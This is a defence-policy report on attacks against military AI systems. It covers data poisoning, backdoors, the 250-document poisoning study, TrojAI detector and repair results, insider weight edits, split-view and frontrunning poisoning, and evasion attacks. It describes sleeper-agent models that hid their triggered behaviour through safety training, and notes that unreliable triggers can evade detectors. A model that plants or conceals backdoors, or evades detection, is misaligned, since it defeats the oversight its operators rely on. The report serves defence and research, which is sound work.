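# Securing Defence AI Systems: Threats, Policy Options and Research Priorities

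## Defence AI systems and the ways they can be attacked

A defence AI system is an AI model together with the data, software, hardware, sensors and people that make it work in military use. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone footage, steer uncrewed aircraft, sort intelligence reports and help staffs plan. Most of the models are built with machine learning, which means they learn from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. To teach a model to recognise tanks, for instance, a training program runs over many example images and adjusts the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, until the model gives the right label most of the time. An enemy can attack the computers and radio links around a model, as with any military equipment, and can also attack what the model has learned.

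### The scale of military use

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, traces it to Project Maven, a 2017 programme for labelling drone imagery. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports, and marks possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. Its vision models learned from millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and NATO acquired a version in March 2025. Palantir maintains that people, not its software, select and approve targets.

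Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026 during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the Pentagon, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that Maven processes some 6 million pages of text a day, and that an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves.

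GenAI.mil is a separate portal that has given Pentagon staff access to commercial language models since December 2025, mostly for office work. Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a larger number from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two counts conflict, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal, but Mazol's may be older. Staff have also built about 100,000 agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps) on the portal, and the Pentagon plans to put the newest models on its secret and top-secret networks. All these figures come from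 officials, and they measure how much the portal is used, not how accurate its output is.

### One model, from first image to retirement

A small reconnaissance drone might carry a camera and a recognition model that draws a box round each vehicle below and labels it as a tank, lorry or bus. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examine such models from data collection to operation and find that each stage adds a way to attack them.

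The developers first need thousands of aerial pictures of vehicles, in sun and snow, in the open and partly hidden by trees. They take these from their own flights and exercises and, where those run short, from public or commercial collections. Anyone who can add to a public collection can try data poisoning, which means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An enemy can also corrupt the data without using a computer, because much of the useful footage shows its own vehicles. As Marcus Comiter pointed out in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it can change its behaviour so that the collected data are wrong from the start.

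People then mark each vehicle and label what it is. The work is slow, and Comiter expected armed forces to give it to large numbers of non-experts or to outside firms. A labeller paid by the enemy can mark lorries as tanks, and the model will learn the error.

Most teams start from a pre-trained model, which has already learned general shapes and textures from other images, and continue its training on their own pictures with open-source software. An attacker who tampers with either the pre-trained model or the software also influences the finished model. The finished model is an ordinary file, so an intruder on the computer that stores it can replace it. Engineers also have to compress the model to fit it on a drone, for instance by rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the side effects of this rounding triggered malicious behaviour.

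Before the drone flies, testers run the model on images that were not in its training data, and a responsible official grants an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the system's security risk and allows it to run on a military network. Ordinary tests will miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, because the test images do not contain the trigger. They can also miss a fault that appears when the model is compressed, if the testers examined only the full-size version. An attacker who can swap the model file after approval bypasses the tests.

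The enemy has the most direct access to the model when the drone is in use, because the model's input is images of the enemy's own vehicles. Paint, netting or dummy vehicles may change the label the model assigns, though it is harder to say how often such tricks work outside a laboratory. Jamming can cut the drone's link to its operator, and some drones will come down in enemy-held territory with the model still on board.

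After the drone is retired, copies of its model and training images remain on servers, on laptops and in contractors' archives. An attacker can practise on an old copy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attacks in which an adversary designs a deceptive input on one model and then uses it against another. A successor trained on the same images is a promising target. Disposal therefore has to cover the files as well as the aircraft.

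### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort these failures by the property the attacker breaks. Confidentiality means only authorised people can learn what a system contains. Integrity means data and outputs stay as the designers intended. Availability means users get timely, reliable service.

*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, gives military examples of failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when an outsider works out classified training data from a model's behaviour. (NIST puts this under "privacy", the usual term among machine-learning researchers.) In the drone example, the enemy might learn which of its vehicle types the developers had photographed and which they had missed. Integrity fails when a model mistakes friendly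 forces for hostile ones, or when someone alters drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. Shaza Arif, writing for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site, gives the naval example of poisoning a sonar model so that it can no longer tell friendly ships from hostile ones. Availability fails when an attack on the AI that manages supplies leaves units short at a critical moment. Saltini notes that this last kind of attack is not unique to AI.

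Energy-latency attacks, as NIST calls them, are specific to AI systems. The attacker sends inputs that force a model to do as much computation as possible. A drone has a small processor and a limited battery, so its model might not label a vehicle until after the vehicle has driven off.

The categories overlap. Comiter describes an attack that makes a security camera raise the alarm at stray cats and blowing trees until its operators switch it off, so an integrity failure (wrong outputs) leads to a loss of availability. For models that generate text or images, NIST adds the category of misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's restrictions on the model.

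### Attackers by goal, access and knowledge

The same drone will face attackers with different goals. Comiter distinguishes between causing damage, hiding something and destroying operators' faith in a system. A commander trying to hide a moving column of tanks needs only a few missed detections at the right time. Someone who wants the whole drone fleet grounded needs errors that are frequent and easy to notice.

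NIST describes an attacker's access in terms of six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth capability is a restricted one, in which attackers can plant images in a training set but cannot choose their labels. Backdoors require a lot of access, because an attacker who plants one through the data must influence the training set and then, perhaps years later, put the trigger in front of the camera.

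An adversary's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong and justifies it mainly as a worst-case test. The assumption is more realistic for a drone that flies over enemy territory, since one captured aircraft may reveal both the design and the weights.

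Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker has to be. Saltini argues that breaking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one, which would put attacks within reach of poorer states and non-state groups. Comiter expected programmers to package the methods into simple tools, as happened with deepfake videos. Smith and Ingram are more sceptical of the mathematical attacks that fill the research literature, because many depend on calculating exactly how to alter each pixel and may fail in real operations. They argue that breaking into the software around the model is often more practical if the attacker has access to the network. A militia would find it hard to get that access to a military network. Attacks by weaker groups are more plausible where a system takes in public material, or where the attackers control the scene in front of the sensor.

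The access requirements below largely follow NIST, and the last column is inferred from them. A well-funded intelligence service could attempt any of these attacks.

| Attack | Stage | Access needed | Effect | Plausible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Collection, labelling | Part of the training images or their labels | Errors on one type of vehicle, or lower accuracy overall | State service; insider at a labelling firm; almost anyone, where developers use public data |
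| Backdoor | Training, then use | Training data or code, and later the input | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears | State service with an insider or a supplier |
| Tampering with the model | Training to deployment | The model file | Whatever behaviour the attacker builds in | State hackers; insider; dishonest supplier |
| Evasion attack (changing what a finished model sees so that it gives a wrong answer) | Use | The vehicle, its surroundings or the video feed | Missed or mislabelled vehicle | Any armed opponent; refined versions call for knowledge of the model |
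| Prompt injection (text hidden in material that a language model reads, which the model then obeys as an instruction) | Use | A document, message or web page that will reach the model | False summary, leaked data or unwanted action | Anyone who can get text into the feed |
| Model extraction, including distillation (training one model on another's outputs in order to copy its abilities) | Use | Many queries and their answers | A copy on which to rehearse other attacks | State service or rival developer with an account |
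| Recovery of training data | Use, retirement | Queries, or a copy of the weights | Exposure of secret images or sources | State service; whoever captures the equipment |
| Energy-latency attack | Use | Queries or other inputs | Late answers, drained battery | Opponent who can reach the input |
| Jamming, network intrusion or physical damage | Any | Radio range, a network foothold or a weapon | Loss of data, links or service | Any organised armed force |

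### What sets military settings apart

While civilian models face fraudsters and vandals, a recognition model used in war faces an organisation with a budget, an intelligence service and strong reasons to study it. Comiter warned that an adversary may save a working attack for extremely important situations to keep it secret. A model's good record in minor engagements is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a major one.

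Military data are scarce. There are few pictures of an enemy's newest armoured vehicle, for example, and they are expensive to collect and label, so different branches have good reason to share datasets. Comiter saw a shared dataset as a single point of failure, because an attacker who poisons it affects every model later trained on it, and one who steals it can prepare deceptions against all of those models.

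Isolating a defence network keeps many intruders out, but it also cuts the network off from the computing power and frequent updates that commercial models rely on. Mazol noted that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. Drones at the front often lack the bandwidth to send video back to a distant server, so the model has to run on the drone itself, where the enemy can capture it. Comiter expected such equipment to be captured routinely, and wanted armed forces to protect the models on it as carefully as they protect the secrets of an aircraft or a weapon.

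Updates are also slow. Stanley has said that approval to operate can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is reviewing the process to speed it up, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. If a retrained model had to repeat the whole process, an enemy who had found a paint scheme that defeats the drone could keep using it for more than a year.

### Are these vulnerabilities new?

Researchers knew about attacks on AI systems long before the military had reason to. NIST dates the first demonstrated attacks on spam filters to 2004, and two teams independently found an effective way to fool image-recognition models in 2013. Comiter's 2019 report brought the subject to a policy audience, with a chapter on the military and a proposal for compulsory security standards in government AI. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In *Defending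 America in the AI Era*, part of its 2021 final report, the commission judged the US government unprepared to defend the country in the coming AI era and warned of new classes of threat. According to Dakota Digital Academy's *AI Security*, more than 19 of the commission's recommendations were included in the fiscal year 2021 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US law that sets defence policy.

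Whether the threats are new is still disputed. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. An adversary can steal weights, poison data, blind sensors, disable relays or destroy hardware, and military planners are already familiar with theft, sabotage and jamming. The study argues that the consequences do change, because once commanders depend on these systems, interference can affect NATO's ability to see, decide and act under pressure. It considers people the most vulnerable element, since they fall for phishing and lose skills that they hand over to machines. It also expects complex AI systems to break down by themselves, which would make foreign interference hard to tell from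 an ordinary fault.

Comiter took the opposite position. A conventional vulnerability is usually a coding mistake that a programmer can correct once it is found. A recognition model is vulnerable because of the way it learns. It picks up patterns that work on its training images, but some of them are brittle, and an attacker can disturb them without breaking into anything. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) likewise warned that the hacking of AI receives too little attention, in a CSET article explaining that an attack can succeed without access to the network the model runs on. In July 2022, CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center had asked a workshop how far standard cybersecurity processes can handle AI vulnerabilities (CSET, 2023).

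The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new kind of attack. If the test is the attacker's aim, the Atlantic Council has the better case. Comiter himself compares attacks on AI to the inflatable tanks the Allies used to mislead German reconnaissance before D-Day, which fooled human analysts. He also accepts that many attacks on AI begin with an ordinary break-in to steal or alter data, so ordinary cyber defence makes them harder to carry out.

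AI flaws differ more clearly from ordinary software flaws when it comes to repair. A software engineer can often find the faulty lines, change them and check the change. Nobody can identify and correct the weights that make a model mistake one tank for a bus with the same confidence, so the usual remedy is to retrain the model on new examples and test it again. Six years after Comiter, NIST still found that widely used learning algorithms had no security proofs of the kind that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences against evasion. An armed force that follows the Atlantic Council's advice on cyber hygiene and backup systems will stop many attacks on its drones, but it will still have to plan for weaknesses in the recognition model that it cannot fully find or remove.

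## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Developers usually fix a flawed recognition model by retraining it, which works only if the new training data are sound. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker exploits this dependence by altering the data, which then changes the model's weights when the defender trains on it. The attacker does not need to touch the finished model.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

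Researchers often describe poisoning as two problems, one nested inside the other. The attacker picks some data, the defender unknowingly trains on it, and the attacker's success depends on how the trained model behaves:

> Attacker: choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to maximise A(θ′)
>
> Defender: find θ′, the value of θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

D is the clean training data and P is the set of poisoned items. |P| is the number of poisoned items, and k is the most the attacker can get into the collection. The defender trains on the combined data, D ∪ P. θ (theta) stands for any possible setting of the model's weights, and the loss, L, measures how badly a model with those weights fits the training data. Training searches for the weights with the smallest loss, and θ′ is the result. A is the attacker's score, which depends on the trained model's behaviour and not on the data themselves.

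On the reconnaissance drone, P might be 200 photographs that a bribed labeller handles, and A might be the share of tanks that the finished model classifies as lorries. The defender can carry out the second step correctly and still produce a compromised model, because a training program that fits its data well will also fit the poisoned photographs.

Solving the attacker's half of the problem exactly would require knowing D and training a new model for every candidate P. Few attackers can do either, so they rely on methods that have worked on other models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a choice.

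### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

The formula covers three aims, depending on what A measures. When the aim is general degradation, A is the error rate on ordinary inputs. In research cited by ExecutiveGov, poisoning 3% of the training data cut accuracy by 11%, but the figure is third-hand and comes without details of the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on US policy, calls such attacks sabotage and considers them relatively easy to catch because routine performance tests reveal the damage.

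Targeted errors are harder to see. If one test image in a hundred shows a particular missile launcher, a model can mislabel every launcher and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), describes a similar medical case from 2018, in which small targeted changes to patient data misdirected models concerned with warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

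For a backdoor, A is high only if the model misbehaves when the trigger is present and passes ordinary tests when it is absent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports in its literature review that the first published backdoor in an image model made it misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. Later researchers did away with the obvious mark. Some used a natural feature, such as a red car, as the trigger, so they changed only the labels and left the images unaltered. Others produced "clean-label" poison, in which no single training example looks suspicious, so an inspector searching for strange stickers or wrong labels would find nothing.

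### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The number of poisoned samples would then have to grow with the size of the training set, and poisoning a very large model would take an unrealistic volume of text. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

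The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. The standard training set had about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to learn a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

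The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already indicates visible damage. Models of every size ended training with increases above 200 when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no protection, possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

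Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. The team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor had similar success once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. The team also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished model with a smaller dataset. This backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

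Some accounts have since applied the 250-document finding more broadly than the evidence supports. ExecutiveGov reports that 250 documents suffice for a language model "of any size", and Banerjee and Aarne read the study in much the same way. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds beyond that. The experiment also only taught models to produce gibberish, and earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or switch off a model's safeguards. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would make an intelligence model quietly understate one country's missile stocks.

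The study also stopped before the extra training that developers give a model to make it helpful and safe. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Reese and colleagues, however, describe "sleeper agent" models whose backdoors survived standard safety training. Training against hostile prompts sometimes taught those models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. But the researchers had not planted these backdoors during the first stage of training, so the result does not show what would happen to a backdoor planted through 250 documents in a web collection.

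The study establishes that a defender should count poisoned items rather than measure them as a percentage of the training data. It provides less evidence on how easily an attacker can place them. Anthropic points out that the main obstacle was already access to the training set rather than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

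### Follow-ups and real cases

Some 2026 work studies attacks that do not involve training data. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack split between two files that accompany a language model. A wrapper script prepares the user's question and formats the answer, while a configuration file holds settings. The wrapper contained a disguised marker and the configuration file contained coded values. The wrapper changed the model's finished answer, for instance by adding text at the top, only when the marker and the values matched.

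The researchers tried this on fifteen models that read text or images. They changed neither the weights nor the training data, so a perfect audit of both would find nothing. Inspection easily exposed the trigger when it was all in one file, but someone who examined the files one at a time could miss a trigger split across them.

Despite its name, conjunctive poisoning is software tampering, and it does not confirm or extend the 250-document result. The attack works only if the running system's settings contain a secret key, and a contractor or insider could put one there more easily than a stranger who uploads files to a public site. The remedy is to verify wrappers and configuration files along with the weights, and Arif and colleagues propose a small program that does this each time the model runs.

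Few real poisoning attacks have been documented, and accounts differ. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen outside research, and that scans of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Both accounts can be true, since the DeepSeek case involved one person acting without a coordinated campaign.

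Hershkovitz argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical and gives four cases. Users changed how Microsoft's Tay chatbot behaved in 2016 by talking to it. The pro-Russian Pravda network placed propaganda where AI developers might collect it. The other two cases are the warfarin study and work on the weaknesses of Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of captioned images. None of the four involved a military model with a hidden trigger. They are good evidence that public data are exposed, but weaker evidence that states are already planting backdoors in weapons.

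### What a random check would find

Suppose 250 poisoned items sit in a collection of 1,000,000 and inspectors examine 1,000 items at random. Each item has a 99.975% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%. The inspectors will therefore find at least one poisoned item about 22% of the time. To raise that to 95%, they would have to examine about 12,000 items.

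Both figures hold only if inspectors recognise every poisoned item they check. If they recognise only one in ten, they will need about 120,000 checks instead of 12,000. If the poison is clean-label and they recognise none, no number of checks will help.

Inspecting a sample also leaves most of the poisoned items in the collection. A sample of 12,000 contains three of the 250 poisoned items on average, and removing those leaves 247. To reduce the number to 100, the level at which the attack in the October 2025 study failed, inspectors would have to read about 60% of the collection. Finding even one poisoned item is still useful, because investigators can trace its source and search for similar items.

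The 12,000 checks amount to 1.2% of the collection, and that percentage stays the same for larger collections as long as the attacker still needs only 250 items. The defender's work therefore grows with the dataset while the attacker's does not. For the largest model in the study, 1.2% of the training text is about 3 billion tokens, which no team of people could read. In a military collection of 50,000 vehicle photographs, 250 of them poisoned, about 600 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The count of 250 comes from language models and may not fit image models, so this example shows only how the size of the collection affects the work. Small datasets from controlled sources are much easier to audit, which is a reason to use them where the task allows.

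### TrojAI: searching the finished model

A buyer often receives a model without its training data and can audit only the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, designed its TrojAI programme for that situation. The programme started work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

NIST and other test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, found objects in images, handled text, played simple games or detected malicious software. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The testers published some models for practice and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines without internet access, so nobody could examine the secret models by hand.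 Later rounds offered fewer practice models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

The detectors fell into two families. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It computes features such as the average, extremes and spread of each layer's weights, and learns from known examples which patterns suggest a backdoor. It is fast, but it needs comparable clean and backdoored models to learn from. It also yields only a probability and does not indicate what the trigger is.

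Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour, repeatedly adjusting an input to find a small change that forces the model into a particular answer. If the same small patch turns nearly every vehicle into a bus, someone may have planted it as a trigger. The method takes much more computing, but it can give investigators a candidate trigger to examine. For language models, the most successful team searched for the attacker's intended output rather than the trigger, because a model given the first word of a planted sentence tends to produce the rest almost automatically.

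TrojAI's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares one weight-analysis method with the best listed trigger-inversion result in the same round.

| Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
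|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Navigating a simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigating a randomised game, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The object-detection rounds come closest to the drone's task. Weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion in the first of these rounds but no better than guessing in the second, so certifying a backdoor detector on one set of models is not a good reason to trust it on the next. Many backdoor detectors for image models did poorly when the testers ran them on models from other rounds, though some teams' later entries transferred better.

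### Where the detectors fail

Weight analysis becomes less effective as models grow. A large model has many more weights than a simple task needs, and a backdoor can be spread thinly among them. Trigger inversion searches for a small, consistent trigger, so it is less reliable when the trigger is large, varied or close to a natural pattern.

Clean models also cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues call one cause "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut as easily as a planted trigger, so a false alarm may still point to a fault that needs repair. But it does not prove sabotage, a distinction that would matter to a commander deciding whether to suspect a contractor.

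Half of the models in TrojAI's tests had backdoors. The share in real stocks will presumably be far smaller, so a larger proportion of alarms will be false. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Scanning 1,000 models would then produce about 100 false alarms and, usually, one correct one. Such a detector is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but an armed force could not withdraw every model it flags.

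Four teams reached a perfect score of 1.00 in the April 2024 round on language models, but the test set held only 12 models, and every planted trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. When testers later tried those teams' best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly random guessing. An attacker willing to accept a trigger that sometimes fails might therefore make a backdoor much harder to detect. The effect was much smaller in a round on question answering, where the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Even so, Reese and colleagues regard today's large language models as an unsolved problem, because the possible triggers include ideas and the course of a conversation as well as fixed phrases.

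### What removal costs

Once a scan has found a backdoor, the owner can discard the model or try to repair it. Retraining from scratch on verified data is the surer course, but it is expensive and the buyer may not have the data. TrojAI therefore tested repairs and gave each a fidelity score:

> Fidelity = (share of the trigger's success that the repair removes) × (share of normal performance that the model keeps)

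A score of 1 means that the trigger no longer works and the model performs as well as before. On image models, pruning (deleting selected weights) scored 0.52. After pruning, the trigger still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was 71% for backdoored models but only 51% for models that were never backdoored. Pruning every model as a precaution would therefore seriously damage clean ones.

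A method from the research institute SRI did far better. It compares the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, and corrects the activity before the model answers. It scored 0.97 and kept accuracy at 96% or more, though the trigger still worked 7% of the time. But SRI trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and few armed forces will have such a collection for their own equipment.

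Repairs to language models achieved much less. The best entry scored 0.52 and left triggers working about 66% of the time, a modest improvement on NIST's own example entry, which scored 0.45 and left them working 76% of the time. These scores overstate the repairs' success because the test set included clean models, which count as having no trigger left to remove. Another team cut the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but its models' score on a broad multiple-choice examination fell to 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. The example entry's models scored about 59%.

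None of the methods could guarantee complete removal. A unit that puts a repaired model back into service should still treat it as suspect and keep it away from tasks where one triggered error could kill someone.

### Insiders

An employee with legitimate access can avoid most of the difficulties an outside attacker faces. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code. Public details are limited, but the case suggests that even a junior employee can do harm. Souly and colleagues note that hostile workers could also infiltrate contractors that supply fine-tuning data.

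An insider can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without changing the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a way to do this to a language model using only 15 clean examples and poisoned versions of them. In tests on two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, the trigger often worked nearly every time and ordinary performance hardly changed. For someone with permission to write to the model file, this is far less work than getting poisoned data past a data team and waiting for the next training run.

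Defences against insiders mostly limit what one person can do alone and preserve evidence of what they did. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and programmes to spot insider threats. Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which frequently rebuilds its computing environments to remove unauthorised changes. This protects running copies but would not help if an insider had altered the master copy used to rebuild them, so every change to the master needs a second person's approval. A small military AI team may find this hard to arrange, because the same two or three engineers often collect the data, train the model and install it.

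### Checks on the data, and what they miss

The fullest official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity centres of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Its audience includes defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

The guidance describes two cheap ways to poison public collections. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some point to expired domains. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys such a domain and replaces the pictures, so people who download the dataset later get different images from the ones its curators saw. Controlling enough data for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case it cost $60. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia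 just before a scheduled snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. One analysis estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Cryptographic hashes are a good defence against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The curator publishes a hash for each picture, and the user discards every download that does not match. Frontrunning needs a different defence, such as taking snapshots at random times or freezing edits before each snapshot. Neither defence works for text gathered from the open web, where pages change constantly and no curator has approved an original version. The guidance advises organisations that cannot check such data properly to avoid it for now. Armed forces that buy commercial language models are in effect relying on their suppliers' checks.

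The table compares the main checks. A trusted holdout set is test data that the developers collect separately and keep away from anyone who can alter the training data. The gaps in the last column come from both the guidance and the experiments described above.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Items from unknown sources; the origin of poison once someone has found it | False items from a trusted source, such as footage of vehicles the enemy has disguised |
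| Hashes and digital signatures | Changes made after signing | Data that were already bad, and changes by an insider who is entitled to sign |
| Filtering for unusual items | Gibberish, near-duplicates, statistical outliers | Clean-label poison and triggers made from natural features |
| Supplier's certificate | Compromised data that the supplier knows about | Compromised data that the supplier has not noticed |
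| Agreement among several sources | A false caption that appears on one site | Coordinated campaigns; rare subjects with a single source |
| Trusted holdout set | General degradation, and targeted errors on vehicles in the set | Backdoors whose trigger does not appear in the set |

Provenance records and signatures show who supplied a file and whether it has changed, but not whether its contents are accurate. A photograph of a decoy can carry a valid signature. These measures are mainly useful after someone discovers a bad batch of data, because a good record lets the owner find every model trained on it.

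Newer evidence casts doubt on the NSA guidance's recommendation to add enough clean data to outnumber the poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Five months after the guidance, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents still worked when there was more than 20 times as much clean text. Their language-switching test suggests that further training on only clean data can weaken a backdoor, so the advice may still hold if the clean data come after the poison rather than being mixed in with it.

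The guidance also suggests using speed to tell an attack from ordinary drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), since sudden changes are more likely to be hostile. This may help with crude sabotage, but it will not help against a backdoor that an enemy keeps unused until the first day of a war. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and doubts that any single layer of defence can reliably prevent it. He advises the people responsible for a mission to assume that some poisoning will get through, and to run exercises in which the AI gives plausible but wrong answers. For a drone unit, that could mean deciding beforehand which second sensor or human observer must confirm a label before anyone fires.

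## Deceiving sensors and target recognition in the field

An enemy who cannot reach a model's training data can still try an evasion attack, such as painting a vehicle or sticking a printed pattern on its roof. Researchers can nearly always make such attacks work on image files. Fooling a camera on a moving drone is much harder, and the difficulty depends largely on the drone's distance from its target.

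### The smallest change that alters the answer

Researchers usually write the attacker's task as a search:

> Find the smallest change δ, measured by ‖δ‖, for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original image, stored as a list of brightness values, and f(x) is the label the model gives it. δ (delta) is a list of the same length that gives the amount to add to each value. ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the change. One common measure of it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in δ.

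An attacker can make a model label a tank as a bus by slightly changing every value in an image. For each value, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it makes the right label less likely, then moves it a little in that direction. Each change is too small to see, but even a small colour image contains about 150,000 values, and the combined effect can change the label. With that many values, trying changes at random would take too long. The attacker needs the weights of the model, or of a similar one, to do the calculation.

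An attacker who uses a patch can change the pixels in one area of an image as much as they like but cannot change the rest. A person can easily see the patch, and a defence that blocks only tiny changes will not stop it.

### What the attacker must know

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the Pentagon, tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. The target model sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs, and got 73% of them right. The attackers could alter every pixel. When they did not have the target model, they trained a substitute, built the attack on that and tried it on the target.

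| What the attackers knew | Defending model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

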